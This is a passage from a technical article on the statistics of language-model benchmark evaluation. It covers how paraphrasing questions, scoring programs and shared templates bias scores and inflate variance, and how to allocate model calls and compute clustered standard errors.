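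The best remedy is to have people read a random sample of the reformulations without knowing how any model scored on them. The sample needs to be large, because even if a reader finds no faults in 200 paraphrases, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper end of a 95% interval), which could lower a score of 90% by more than a point. Reading only the forms that models failed finds faults faster, but deleting just those faults raises the average too far, because it leaves in the faulty forms where a model happened to match the original answer key.

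### Scoring programs that miss right answers

A model can also answer correctly and get no credit. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with twelve instruction templates, which differed in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. It scored multiple-choice answers in two ways. One compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. In the other, a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the written reply and judged whether it matched the right answer.

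With the first method, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the second, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also give a range of 17 points for the second method, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve templates, so they probably mean 1.7.) Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with their average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA-Diamond it rose from 0.15 to 0.50, which is still low.

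The two methods differ in more than scoring, since the model never writes an answer in the first. The comparison is cleaner on MATH, a set of competition problems, because both methods score written answers there. A program that recognised algebraically equal answers gave almost the same rank correlation as the AI judge, 0.96 in both cases, so a careful program can do as well as a judge.

The paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring rather than a flaw in models. Its human check supports a narrower conclusion, that better scoring steadied the averages but individual answers still depended on the template. People scored one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. On 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond, some templates produced a right answer and others a wrong one.

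A scorer's errors contribute to the wording bias only if their rate differs between forms. If a scoring program misses a share m₀ of the right answers in the original wording and a share m over all forms, its errors add −(m − m₀)a to the bias, where a is the model's accuracy. At 94% accuracy, a rise from 1% to 4% adds −2.8 points. If the program misses the same share on every form, the score is too low but the wording bias doesn't change.

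In a similar case, Opoku and Banahene's length limit cut off 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers on GSM8K. Raising the limit increased the model's score on the original wording from 71% to 93%, but the gap between its scores on original and reworded questions stayed within one percentage point of zero.

Some prompts produce more unreadable replies than others. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) asked Gemma3 27b to grade journal articles with 58 similar prompts and a limit of ten tokens per reply. For some articles, certain prompts produced the start of a written report instead of a grade, and repeating the same prompt ten times gave ten unusable replies. Mixing prompts made it less likely that an article would get no grade. Scoring unreadable replies as wrong lowers the average, and dropping them changes which items it covers, so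 an evaluator should count them separately for each form before choosing either option.

It also helps to review answers that the scorer marked wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark of elementary questions that strong models sometimes fail. A second AI model reviewed the failures of 18 models and flagged only 3% as possibly right.

### Reformulations chosen because models fail them

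*Humanity's First Exam* has a different source of bias. It consists of 136 families, each with one seed question and three variants that change surface details such as names, clause order or image layout. Kelly and colleagues ran each candidate variant four times on each of seven models and kept it only if at least one of the 28 attempts failed.

A filter like this changes the average even if every variant is sound. Suppose half of the candidates are easy, with a 1% chance of failure on each attempt, and half are harder, with a 10% chance. The filter keeps a candidate if at least one of 28 attempts fails. If attempts are independent, it keeps an easy candidate with probability 1 − 0.99²⁸, or about 25%, and a harder one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁸, or about 95%. Harder candidates then make up 79% of the benchmark instead of 50%. A new model with the same failure rates would score 91.9% on the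 benchmark, compared with 94.5% on all the candidates.

Selecting questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions, because even a perfect model fails a question with a wrong answer key. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 families whose seed questions people had found easy, they threw out 115 for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. Finally, they cut each remaining family from five prompts to four. Where the audit had flagged no variant, they dropped a redundant one that models passed most often, so this step also selected prompts based on model results.

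The seed questions, like the variants, were filtered to keep ones that models failed, which keeps the two kinds of prompt comparable. Among the top 12 models, the share of prompts that a model answers correctly in all four attempts differs by at most 4.5 points between seeds and variants. If only the variants had been filtered, the filtering alone would have pushed the average below the score on the seeds.

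Filtering both removes most of that difference, but the whole benchmark is still harder than a neutral sample. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, describing it as a set of tasks selected to expose blind spots, which is a reasonable design for finding failures. An evaluator who wants the average-wording target should instead fix the reformulations before any model answers them, or keep a random subset unfiltered.

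### When the bias cancels between two models

Many evaluators only want to know which of two models is better. The bias cancels out of that comparison if rewording lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. The table shows what happens to a 10-point lead in some hypothetical cases where model A scores 90% and model B scores 80% with the original wording.

| What happens on the reworded questions | A | B | A's lead |
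|---|---|---|---|
| 5% no longer match the key (four options) | 85.7 | 76.3 | 9.3 |
| The scorer misses 5% of both models' right answers | 85.5 | 76.0 | 9.5 |
| The scorer misses 5% of A's right answers only | 85.5 | 80.0 | 5.5 |
| A loses 3 of the 12 points it gained from leaked questions | 87.0 | 80.0 | 7.0 |

Faults shared by both models shrink the lead slightly without changing the order, but a fault that affects only one model directly biases the comparison. In the last row, A would have scored 78% without the leak, so B is the better model, yet A still leads by 7 points after rewording.

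Scoring errors are often one-sided. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 open models on the same 3,679 questions in 26 set-ups that varied option order, prompt format and scoring method. Across the set-ups, gemma4-31b scored between 31% and 89%, and llama3.1-8b between 46% and 65%. The choice between reading a written answer and comparing probabilities mattered most, but only two set-ups used probabilities, and those two also had their own prompt formats.

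With paraphrases and consistent scoring, the biases are usually more alike across models. All 13 models in the earlier study by Faghih and colleagues lost between 3.3 and 6.4 points on GSM8K, so the gap between any two of them changed by at most about 3 points. The effects varied more on TruthfulQA, where rewording raised Qwen3-4B's score by 2.9 points and lowered Qwen3-32B's by 3.9, cutting the larger model's lead from 29.5 points to 22.7. Some of that change may be chance, since the test had only 511 questions.

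The biases can have opposite signs when only one model has trained on the test. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), a clean vision-language model scored 44.2% on the RealWorldQA benchmark and 52.0% on altered versions of its items. A copy that had trained on the benchmark scored 55.8% and 32.7%, which put it about 12 points ahead on the originals and 19 points behind on the altered items. These alterations go further than rewording, so ordinary paraphrases would probably reveal less.

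An evaluator can look for one-sided bias by giving both models the same forms, scoring them the same way and comparing how much each loses. If one loses far more than the other, questions that have never been public can help show why. A model that loses just as much when the evaluator rewords those questions is not relying on memory. This check needs many questions. In Opoku and Banahene's simulations for GSM8K, a test with 200 benchmark questions and 200 private ones detected a planted 10-point advantage only 13% of the time, and increasing the benchmark questions to 800 raised that to 58%.

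## How much of the noise in a score comes from wording?

Averaging over reformulations can remove only the variance between forms of the same item, so its value depends on that variance's share of the total. Published estimates of this share range from under 3% to more than half. They differ mostly because researchers changed different things in the prompts and divided by different totals.

The share of the variance that averaging cannot remove is the *intra-orbit correlation*, ρ = σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ_W²). If ρ is 0.9, averaging over every equivalent form of the prompt removes a tenth of the variance and shortens the error bars by 5%. If ρ is 0.5, the error bars shorten by 29%.

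### Rewriting the instructions

The low estimate comes from Messing, who had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 answer 200 MMLU questions, worded as published, under four different instructions. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the instructions. Messing then fitted a statistical model that treats each result as the sum of effects for the question, the prompt, the AI model and each pairing of these, plus a remainder. Differences between questions on the same subject account for 72.2% of the variance of the benchmark score, while all the terms that involve the prompt add up to 2.7%.

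Even so, spreading model calls over several prompts paid off. In a simulation, Messing compared three ways of spending the same number of calls:

- ask each question three times with one prompt;
- ask as many questions as possible, once each, with one prompt;
- let the fitted variances decide how many questions, prompts and repeats to use.

The third plan's typical error was roughly half that of ordinary single-prompt evaluation. Its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at least 98% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the single-prompt plans.

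Varying the prompt could halve the error, even though prompts account for 2.7% of the variance, because the simulated evaluator had only 200 questions. The second plan stopped improving once it had used them all. The target was then accuracy on those 200 questions, so no error from sampling questions remained, and most of the remaining error came from the choice of prompt. Varying the prompt would have helped far less if the evaluator had wanted generalized accuracy, over all questions of this kind.

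### Rewriting the judge's instructions

Messing also analysed AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether models respond safely to hazardous requests. Three AI judges labelled 141 responses as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the judges' instructions, three temperatures (settings for how random the output is) and eight repeats. The 50,760 judgements cost about $12.

Disagreement between judges about particular responses contributed about 44% of the variance. Variation that the fitted effects didn't explain, much of it between repeats, contributed 28.5%. The effect of the wording on particular responses contributed only 4%. Under the fitted model, using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the final score.

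The exact percentages are fragile because the judges called 94% of the responses safe, so each source's share of the variance depends on the few responses they disagreed about. When Messing measured variance on a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the judges' share rose from 44% to 87%. Disagreement still made up 61% of the variance with stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

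Here too, only the instructions varied, not the hazardous requests, so the 4% doesn't measure how the tested models would have responded to differently worded requests. A language model wrote the alternative instructions, and Messing treats the estimates of prompt sensitivity as lower bounds because such rewrites may be too similar.

### Altering the questions

The high estimate comes from *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA. It altered the prompts in fifteen ways, including typos, deleted short words, stray spaces, rows of quotation marks, emotional appeals and three kinds of paraphrase.

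For each model, one study took the variance of correctness across forms of the same question, averaged it over questions, and divided by the total variance of correctness. This ratio is 1 − ρ, except that it also includes decoding noise. The study collected only one answer per form, so its data can't separate the effect of wording from that noise, and it reports the ratio as an upper bound. The ratio was about half for most of the six open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

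The next table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, for three kinds of alteration. The last column gives the mean change across the three kinds of paraphrase. The prompts for the open-weight models included no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | Quotation marks | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | −4.3 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | −9.3 | −0.8 | −5.0 |
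| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | −7.5 | −4.6 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | −8.5 | −16.5 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 66.4 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5 | −9.3 | −21.6 | +2.6 |

At the default setting, each word had a 50% chance of getting a typo, and few people make typos that often. Paraphrasing changed average accuracy much less than typos did for every model in the table except GPT-5. Average accuracy can't be used to measure how much variance paraphrasing causes, because answers that change from right to wrong offset those that change from wrong to right. The published shares can't be used either, because they combine all kinds of alteration.

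Wording may not be the only reason GPT-5's score dropped on the reworded questions. The scoring program counted only answers inside a special tag, so missing tags might explain part of the drops. They might also partly explain why GPT-5 scored 7.5 points below Qwen3-32B on the original questions, which is surprising for a much stronger model.

MMLU and GPQA had the highest shares, both over half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation. If most models know the material equally well, the remaining differences between them come from sensitivity to the prompt. Guessing is another possible cause, especially on GPQA, which is hard for small models. A model that guesses afresh on every form of a four-option question is right a quarter of the time whatever the question, so all of its variance lies within questions, which would raise the share.

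### Shares of different totals

The figures of 2.7% and one half are shares of different variances. Romanou and colleagues divide by the variance of a single answer, while Messing divides by the variance of a benchmark score averaged over 200 questions and four prompts.

Suppose half the variance of a single answer comes from differences between forms of the same question. Averaging over 200 questions with four forms each divides the variance between questions by 200 and the variance between forms by 800, so the share from forms falls from 50% to 20%. A share of 25%, near the lower limit for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, falls to under 8%. Conversely, a share of 2.7% with four prompts corresponds to at most about 10% with one.

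Wording variance for a single AI model could exceed that 10%. Messing's statistical model has no term for an instruction that causes one AI model to fail on one question. Its question-by-prompt term captures only the effects that the three AI models share, and the rest goes into the remainder along with decoding noise. Romanou and colleagues instead count decoding noise as sensitivity to the prompt.

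The remaining gap probably comes from how the prompts were changed and which models were tested. Typos and deleted words damage the question, while a new instruction leaves it intact. The three models in the MMLU study answered about 84% of the questions correctly, whereas Llama 3.1-8B averaged 43.5% on the six benchmarks and must often have been guessing.

An evaluator who plans to average over paraphrased questions can't use either number directly, because one study did not change the questions and the other mixed paraphrases with typos and padding.

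### From disagreement rates to variances

Faghih and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that evaluator's situation. They gave four models 150 questions from SimpleQA, 102 from TruthfulQA and 150 from GSM8K. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. They could then compare two answers to the same wording with two answers to different wordings.

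Answers to different wordings of a question disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama 3.1-8B on SimpleQA, which got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 6.6% within one wording and 17.2% across wordings.

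These disagreement rates convert into variances. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. Two independent answers disagree if one is right and the other wrong, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). The variance of one answer is p(1 − p), or half that probability. This is true for every question, so the average variance is half the average disagreement rate.

When the wording is fixed, the score's variance is the decoding noise D. When the wording is drawn at random from a large supply, the variance is σ_W² + D, where σ_W² is the variance due to wording.

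| Pair of answers | Disagreement rate | Half of it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different wordings | 17.2% | 0.086 | σ_W² + D |
| Same wording | 6.6% | 0.033 | D |
| Difference | 10.6 points | 0.053 | σ_W² |

The variance of a right-or-wrong answer can't exceed 0.25. Wording therefore accounts for at least 21% of this model's total variance on TruthfulQA, and decoding for at least 13%. The definition in *Brittlebench* combines the two, which would give at least 34%, but more than a third of that comes from decoding. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 102 questions.

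TruthfulQA is also a benchmark on which wording matters a lot, so 21% should not stand in for benchmarks in general.

Setting the temperature to zero makes a model answer any one wording more consistently, but its answers can still differ between wordings. Faghih and colleagues found that at temperature zero, answers to different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4% of cases. Repeated runs of one wording disagreed in at most 4.9%, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.025.

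Any evaluator can make the same calculation with three calls per question, two using one wording and one using another. If the true rates were those of Qwen-3 8B, an estimate of σ_W² from 200 questions would have a standard error of at most about 0.016. That is small enough to distinguish 0.053 from zero, but not to estimate it precisely. All three calls must use the same temperature and scoring method, or the subtraction will include differences that don't come from wording.

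### Decoding noise and comparisons between models

Many evaluators already repeat each question to reduce noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a framework for judging how much that helps. It splits the variance of a score into *data noise*, from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise*, from the model giving different answers to the same question.

The effect of wording can count as data noise or prediction noise, depending on how the evaluator chooses the wording. If every run uses the published wording, a lucky or unlucky phrase affects each run the same way, so its effect is data noise. In the TruthfulQA example, the 0.033 is then prediction noise and the 0.053 is part of the data noise. Repeating the original prompt a thousand times would average out the 0.033 but leave the 0.053 unchanged. If the evaluator instead draws a new wording for each answer,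 both are prediction noise. Wang lists prompt formatting among the possible sources of prediction noise.

Wang's main finding is that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, whereas differences between questions dominate in Messing's MMLU result. The two results are compatible because Wang measures the difference between two models' scores on the same questions. A question that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels in the subtraction. The two models' decoding noise is independent, so it adds up.

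On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise, so data noise made up less than a fifth of the total variance. For two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about one to six, which puts data noise at under 3% of the variance. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers lowers that to between 2 and 4 points.

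Wording effects cancel in the same way only if a phrasing affects both models similarly, and it may not. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's effect on one model only weakly predicts its effect on another, though they studied whole tasks rather than single questions.

Wording can account for a larger share of the variance in a comparison between two models than in either model's own score. Wang finds that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is usually close to the variance of one model's score, so it is at most about 0.25 per question. As a rough estimate, if each model had a wording variance of 0.053 and their wording effects were unrelated, wording would contribute 0.106 to the variance of the difference, or more than 40% of it. Real models probably share some of these effects, which would lower the figure.

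### Is wording sensitivity shrinking?

Larger models are more consistent across wordings on most benchmarks, but they also make fewer errors, and the two effects are hard to separate. Faghih and colleagues compared models of successive sizes in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 families. They also compared six Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on. The table gives the percentage of questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, averaged over the models compared. BFCL is a test of tool use.

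| Benchmark | Smaller model | Next size up | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28.0 | 16.8 | 25.9 | 19.1 |
| MATH-500 | 27.0 | 18.6 | 27.2 | 20.4 |
| BFCL | 30.1 | 23.5 | 29.5 | 32.3 |
| MMLU | 38.8 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 48.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 55.6 | 54.4 | 56.0 | 56.1 |

On GSM8K, moving to the next larger model cut the share of inconsistent questions by 40%. Average accuracy over all wordings rose from 85.7% to 92.6%, which lowers the variance of a right-or-wrong answer by 44%. The noise from wording therefore shrank in absolute terms, but probably not as a share of the total. MATH-500 and MMLU show the same pattern. The share of inconsistent questions is only a proxy for σ_W², since it counts a question that fails in one wording out of seven the same as one that fails in three.

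Thinking made the Qwen3 models more consistent in mathematics and much less consistent on MMLU. The MMLU result is somewhat uncertain because thinking also lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy there by 7.1 points. Longer reasoning rarely hurts accuracy that much on a test of knowledge, so some of the drop could come from answers that were cut off or hard to read.

Romanou and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and sensitivity to wording among open-weight models. For both Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-4B, the variance from wording was similar to or larger than the variance between questions. The two commercial models were more robust, especially to padding. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step raised its accuracy but made it only slightly more robust. The average drop in accuracy from typos, deleted words and extra spaces shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4.

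GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Those models make fewer errors on the older benchmarks, so there is less variance of any kind to remove. On benchmarks hard enough to challenge them, wording could matter as much as it did for their predecessors, and the three-call check can test this with little compute.

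## How should model calls be divided between questions and reformulations?

An evaluator with a budget of 1,000 model calls could ask 1,000 questions once each, or 100 questions in ten forms each. Asking 1,000 questions usually gives a more precise score, because a model's results on ten forms of one question largely repeat each other. Reformulations are worth using mainly when new questions are expensive or unavailable.

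### New questions or new wordings

Suppose the evaluator draws n items at random and asks each in k independently drawn forms. By the earlier formula for sampled forms, the benchmark score then has variance

(σ_B² + σ_W²/k)/n.

Raising the number of items, n, shrinks both variance terms, but raising the number of forms per item, k, shrinks only the second. Even with unlimited reformulations, the variance cannot fall below σ_B²/n, which is ρ times the variance with one form per item. At ρ = 0.8, reformulations can therefore reduce the standard error by at most about 11%, since √0.8 is 0.894. Using 25% more items with one form each would reduce it by the same amount.

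In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the same ceiling for repeated runs of an unchanged prompt. They gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with two prompts and five runs of each. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one. Repetition had little variance to remove, because about 80% of the time a model passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five. These percentages come from one benchmark at a low temperature, and scores could well vary more across paraphrases.

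If the total number of calls is fixed at C = nk, the variance is (kσ_B² + σ_W²)/C, which grows with k. Using one form per item therefore gives the lowest variance, and the two plans have equal variance only if σ_B² is zero. The table assumes 1,000 calls, a total variance of 0.16 per item and ρ = 0.8.

| Items | Forms of each | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.7 |
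| 250 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.6 |

These figures apply when the target is the average score across wordings. An evaluator who wants the score on the original wording also has to allow for the wording bias, which extra calls don't reduce.

When decoding is noisy and the model answers each form once, σ_W² + D replaces σ_W² in the formulas. An evaluator can sometimes remove this noise without extra calls. Miller (2024) points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that when a model answers a multiple-choice question immediately, the probability it gives the right letter is the expected score.

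Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the number of calls. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, chances above one half become 1 and the others become 0. The decoding noise disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the score is no more precise than with one answer sampled per question at the original temperature.

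### When two forms beat two questions

A model call used on a reformulation can reduce variance more than one used on a new question if a model that does well on one form of an item tends to do badly on another. The evaluator then asks different forms of the same item so that the errors offset each other, which statisticians call *antithetic sampling*.

Asking all m forms in the orbits of n items takes nm calls and gives a variance of σ_B²/n. Spending the same calls on nm new items gives (σ_B² + σ_W²)/(nm). The whole orbit does better if

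ρ < 1/m.

The scores of two different, randomly chosen forms of the same item have covariance σ_B² − σ_W²/(m − 1), which is negative under the same condition.

The earlier two-option example, with σ_B² = 0.06 and σ_W² = 0.10, meets this condition, since ρ is 0.375. Running 100 items in both orders gives a standard error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 for running 200 items in one random order each. The extreme case is a model that always answers A. It scores exactly one out of four over the four rotations of any four-option question, so four calls on one question measure its accuracy exactly, while one call on each of four different questions would leave sampling error.

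Antithetic sampling with two forms works if results on the two forms of an item differ in correctness more often than results on two unrelated items. Results on unrelated items differ with probability 2p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy, and this can't exceed 50%. In the study of AI judges comparing summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 reversed 53% of its verdicts when the summaries swapped places. It is therefore slightly better to have that judge compare one pair in both orders than two pairs once each.

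Accurate models rarely qualify. At 95% accuracy, the two orders would have to differ on more than 9.5% of items. The maximum is 10%, so nearly every error would have to depend on the order. The limit is also stricter for larger orbits, since ρ must be below 0.25 for the four rotations and below about 0.04 for all 24 orders.

### When questions cost more than calls

A new question needs someone to write it and check the answer, so it usually costs far more than a model call. Let c_item be the cost of an item and c_call the cost of a call. A budget of n(c_item + k × c_call) then gives the lowest variance when

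k = √[(c_item/c_call) × (σ_W²/σ_B²)].

For example, suppose an item costs $4 and a call costs one cent, a ratio of 400. At ρ = 0.8, σ_W²/σ_B² is 0.25, so the best k is √(400 × 0.25) = 10. The next table shows what a budget of $1,000 buys, again assuming a total variance of 0.16.

| Forms per item | Items | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 249 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 248 | 2.34 |
| 10 | 244 | 2.32 |
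| 25 | 235 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 200 | 2.53 |

Precision hardly changes between 4 and 25 forms, so a rough estimate of the best k is enough. Zhou and colleagues derive the same formula for repeated runs and find a similarly flat curve. On their benchmark, the formula gives a k above 1 once a problem costs more than about 3.5 calls. But k has to be a whole number, and two runs per problem are better than one only if the formula gives a k above √2, which happens once a problem costs more than about 7 calls.

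The cost of a call should include everything that grows with k. If checking each form takes 20 cents' worth of a person's time, a form costs 21 cents instead of 1 cent, and the best k in the example falls from 10 to about 2. Testing several models on the same items also lowers the best k, because each form needs a call to every model while the cost of writing the item stays the same. With 16 models and no checking, the best k is 2.5.

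The evaluator can estimate both variances by running a pilot with each item in k ≥ 2 forms. The average sample variance within items estimates σ_W², including any decoding noise. The variance of the item means, minus the within-item estimate divided by k, estimates σ_B². In tests by Zhou and colleagues, two or three runs on half the problems predicted ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

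*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a pilot of 100 random questions with ten runs each. It follows Miller's rule of repeating each question until the remaining noise within questions is much smaller than the variance between them. That rule shows when further repeats stop helping, but not whether the calls would have helped more on new questions.

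### When there are no new questions

Some benchmarks can't be extended because the experts who wrote them have moved on or the evaluator has already used every item. The evaluator can then use extra calls only for reformulations or repeats. For generalized accuracy, the ceiling still applies, and four forms per item remove three quarters of the variance that reformulations can remove.

This ceiling does not apply to accuracy on a fixed list of questions. Differences between the questions are part of the quantity being measured, so σ_B² drops out and the variance is σ_W²/(nk). On 198 questions with σ_W² = 0.032, the standard error falls from 1.3 points with one random form per question to 0.4 with ten. Once the budget covers every question, only more forms can improve the estimate, which is why varying the prompt helped so much in Messing's simulation with 200 questions.

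On a fixed list, the evaluator can also give more forms to some items than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, recommends *Neyman allocation*, which sets the number of forms in proportion to the standard deviation of the item's score across forms. Suppose 80% of items never vary and the other 20% have a standard deviation of 0.5. Equal allocation gives a variance of 0.05/(nk), where k is the average number of forms per item, and Neyman allocation reduces this to a fifth, 0.01/(nk).

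The evaluator doesn't know the standard deviations beforehand, so the paper proposes a small pilot on every item, followed by a second round on the items that varied. This can bias the scores. Suppose a model gets an item right in 90% of forms, and the evaluator tries two forms and adds eight more only if the results differ. The two results agree 82% of the time, nearly always because both are right. If the evaluator averages all the answers, the item's expected score is 95.8% instead of 90%. Scoring only the second round avoids the bias, as long as every item gets at least one form in that round.

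*Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between runs of the same task to bound the error. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

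### One template for every question, or one each

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws forms separately for each item. Many evaluations instead use one instruction template for the whole benchmark. If that template suits the model, it raises the score on many items at once, and adding items doesn't average out the effect.

Let σ_T² be the variance of the templates' average scores. It is one part of σ_W², and the rest comes from templates that help on some items and hurt on others. If the evaluator draws V templates and uses each on all n items, the score has variance

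σ_B²/n + σ_T²/V + (σ_W² − σ_T²)/(nV).

The middle term doesn't contain n. With V separate draws for each item, the number of calls is the same, but all of σ_W² is divided by nV.

The table assumes that templates' average scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and that the total variance per item is again 0.16. Each item gets one call.

| Items | Standard error, one shared template | Standard error, separate draws |
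|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

Ordinary error bars don't include the shared effect, so they become more misleading as the sample grows. Messing showed this with matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. With one AI judge and one prompt, nominal 95% intervals covered the average over all the judges and prompts reasonably often at 100 matches, but only 78% of the time at 2,000. Both the choice of judge and the prompt contributed to that error.

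A shared judge creates the same problem as a shared template. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) analysed 350,000 judgements and measured reliability as the share of variance in reported scores that reflects real differences between systems. On MT-Bench, two judges with 30 items reached the same reliability, 0.75, as one judge with 77 items. One judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of items. These results are for judges that grade each answer. When judges compared pairs of answers in both orders, the maximum reliability for a single judge rose to 0.986.

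In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) varied the worked examples, task descriptions, prompt formats and option labels, drawing them either once per run or separately for each question. They then measured how strongly results on different questions were correlated across runs. Separate draws lowered the average correlation from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution.

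They also counted the runs needed to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points. The usual method needed about 6.5 and theirs about 3. Their method drew factors separately for each question, but it also varied several factors while the usual method varied only one, so the saving doesn't come from separate draws alone.

Li and colleagues used small samples, with 100 questions from each benchmark subset and 20 runs from which they repeatedly picked subsets. The correlations are also hard to take literally, because with 100 questions and the variance they report, an average correlation of 0.457 would make a single run's score vary by about 30 points, while their plot shows standard deviations of about 5 points at most. The direction of the effect is more secure, since separate draws also made two models less likely to swap places by chance in all 20 plotted combinations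 of benchmark and varied factor.

Drawing templates separately for each item still leaves some error if the pool is small. With four templates, the score converges to the average for those four as items are added. If the evaluator wants to generalise to other templates, an error variance of σ_T²/4 remains however many items there are. A larger pool requires no extra calls, since each item still gets k forms, but someone has to check that every template is sound.

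### Error bars for averaged scores

An evaluator with ten answers to each of 100 questions has 1,000 results, and it is tempting to compute the standard error as if they came from 1,000 questions. If the forms are independent draws, this understates the true standard error by a factor of

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For k = 10 and ρ = 0.8, the factor is √8.2, or about 2.9. With a total variance of 0.16, the evaluator would report a standard error of 1.3 points instead of the correct 3.6. The nominal 95% interval would contain the true score only about half the time.

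The correct calculation uses one number per item. Let ȳᵢ be the average score over the forms of item i, and let ȳ be the mean of those averages. Then

SE = √[Σ(ȳᵢ − ȳ)² / (n(n − 1))].

This needs no estimate of ρ. It allows for decoding noise too, because that noise is already in the item averages.

Miller gives a more general formula, the *clustered standard error*, for related groups of questions. When every question has the same number of forms, it matches the formula above except that n² replaces n(n − 1). Miller's closest example to reformulation is MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The clustered standard error was 1.62 points, 1.88 times the standard error calculated by treating all 2,500 versions as independent. That ratio corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28. Translations usually change a question more than paraphrases do, so paraphrases would probably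 have a higher ρ and a larger standard error.

Zhou and colleagues found that pooling five runs per problem made intervals about half as wide as they should be for new problems. The same intervals were about twice as wide as they should be for the fixed set of problems, because they included differences in difficulty between problems as noise. With correct intervals for new problems, the data couldn't separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard.

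Questions often end up with different numbers of versions because some paraphrases fail the checks. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, had up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, 2,131 prompts in all. Averaging over all prompts gives less weight to questions with fewer versions, and those questions may be unusual in other ways. Averaging each question's scores across its versions first gives every question the same weight.

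The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also works if the evaluator resamples whole items with all their forms. Kelly and colleagues resample their 136 families of prompts this way, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrased questions. The Python library *evalci* (2026) includes clustered standard errors for comparing models.

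None of these methods captures the effect of a template that every item shares. With V shared templates, the evaluator can add the variance of their average scores, divided by V, to the squared standard error. But a handful of templates gives an imprecise estimate of that variance. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial with simulated ratings, estimated the variance between four prompts at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases.

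### Comparing two models

To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same forms of the same items and take the difference dᵢ between their averages on each item. The standard error formula then uses dᵢ in place of ȳᵢ. Miller recommends this paired calculation because difficulty that the two models share cancels in the difference.

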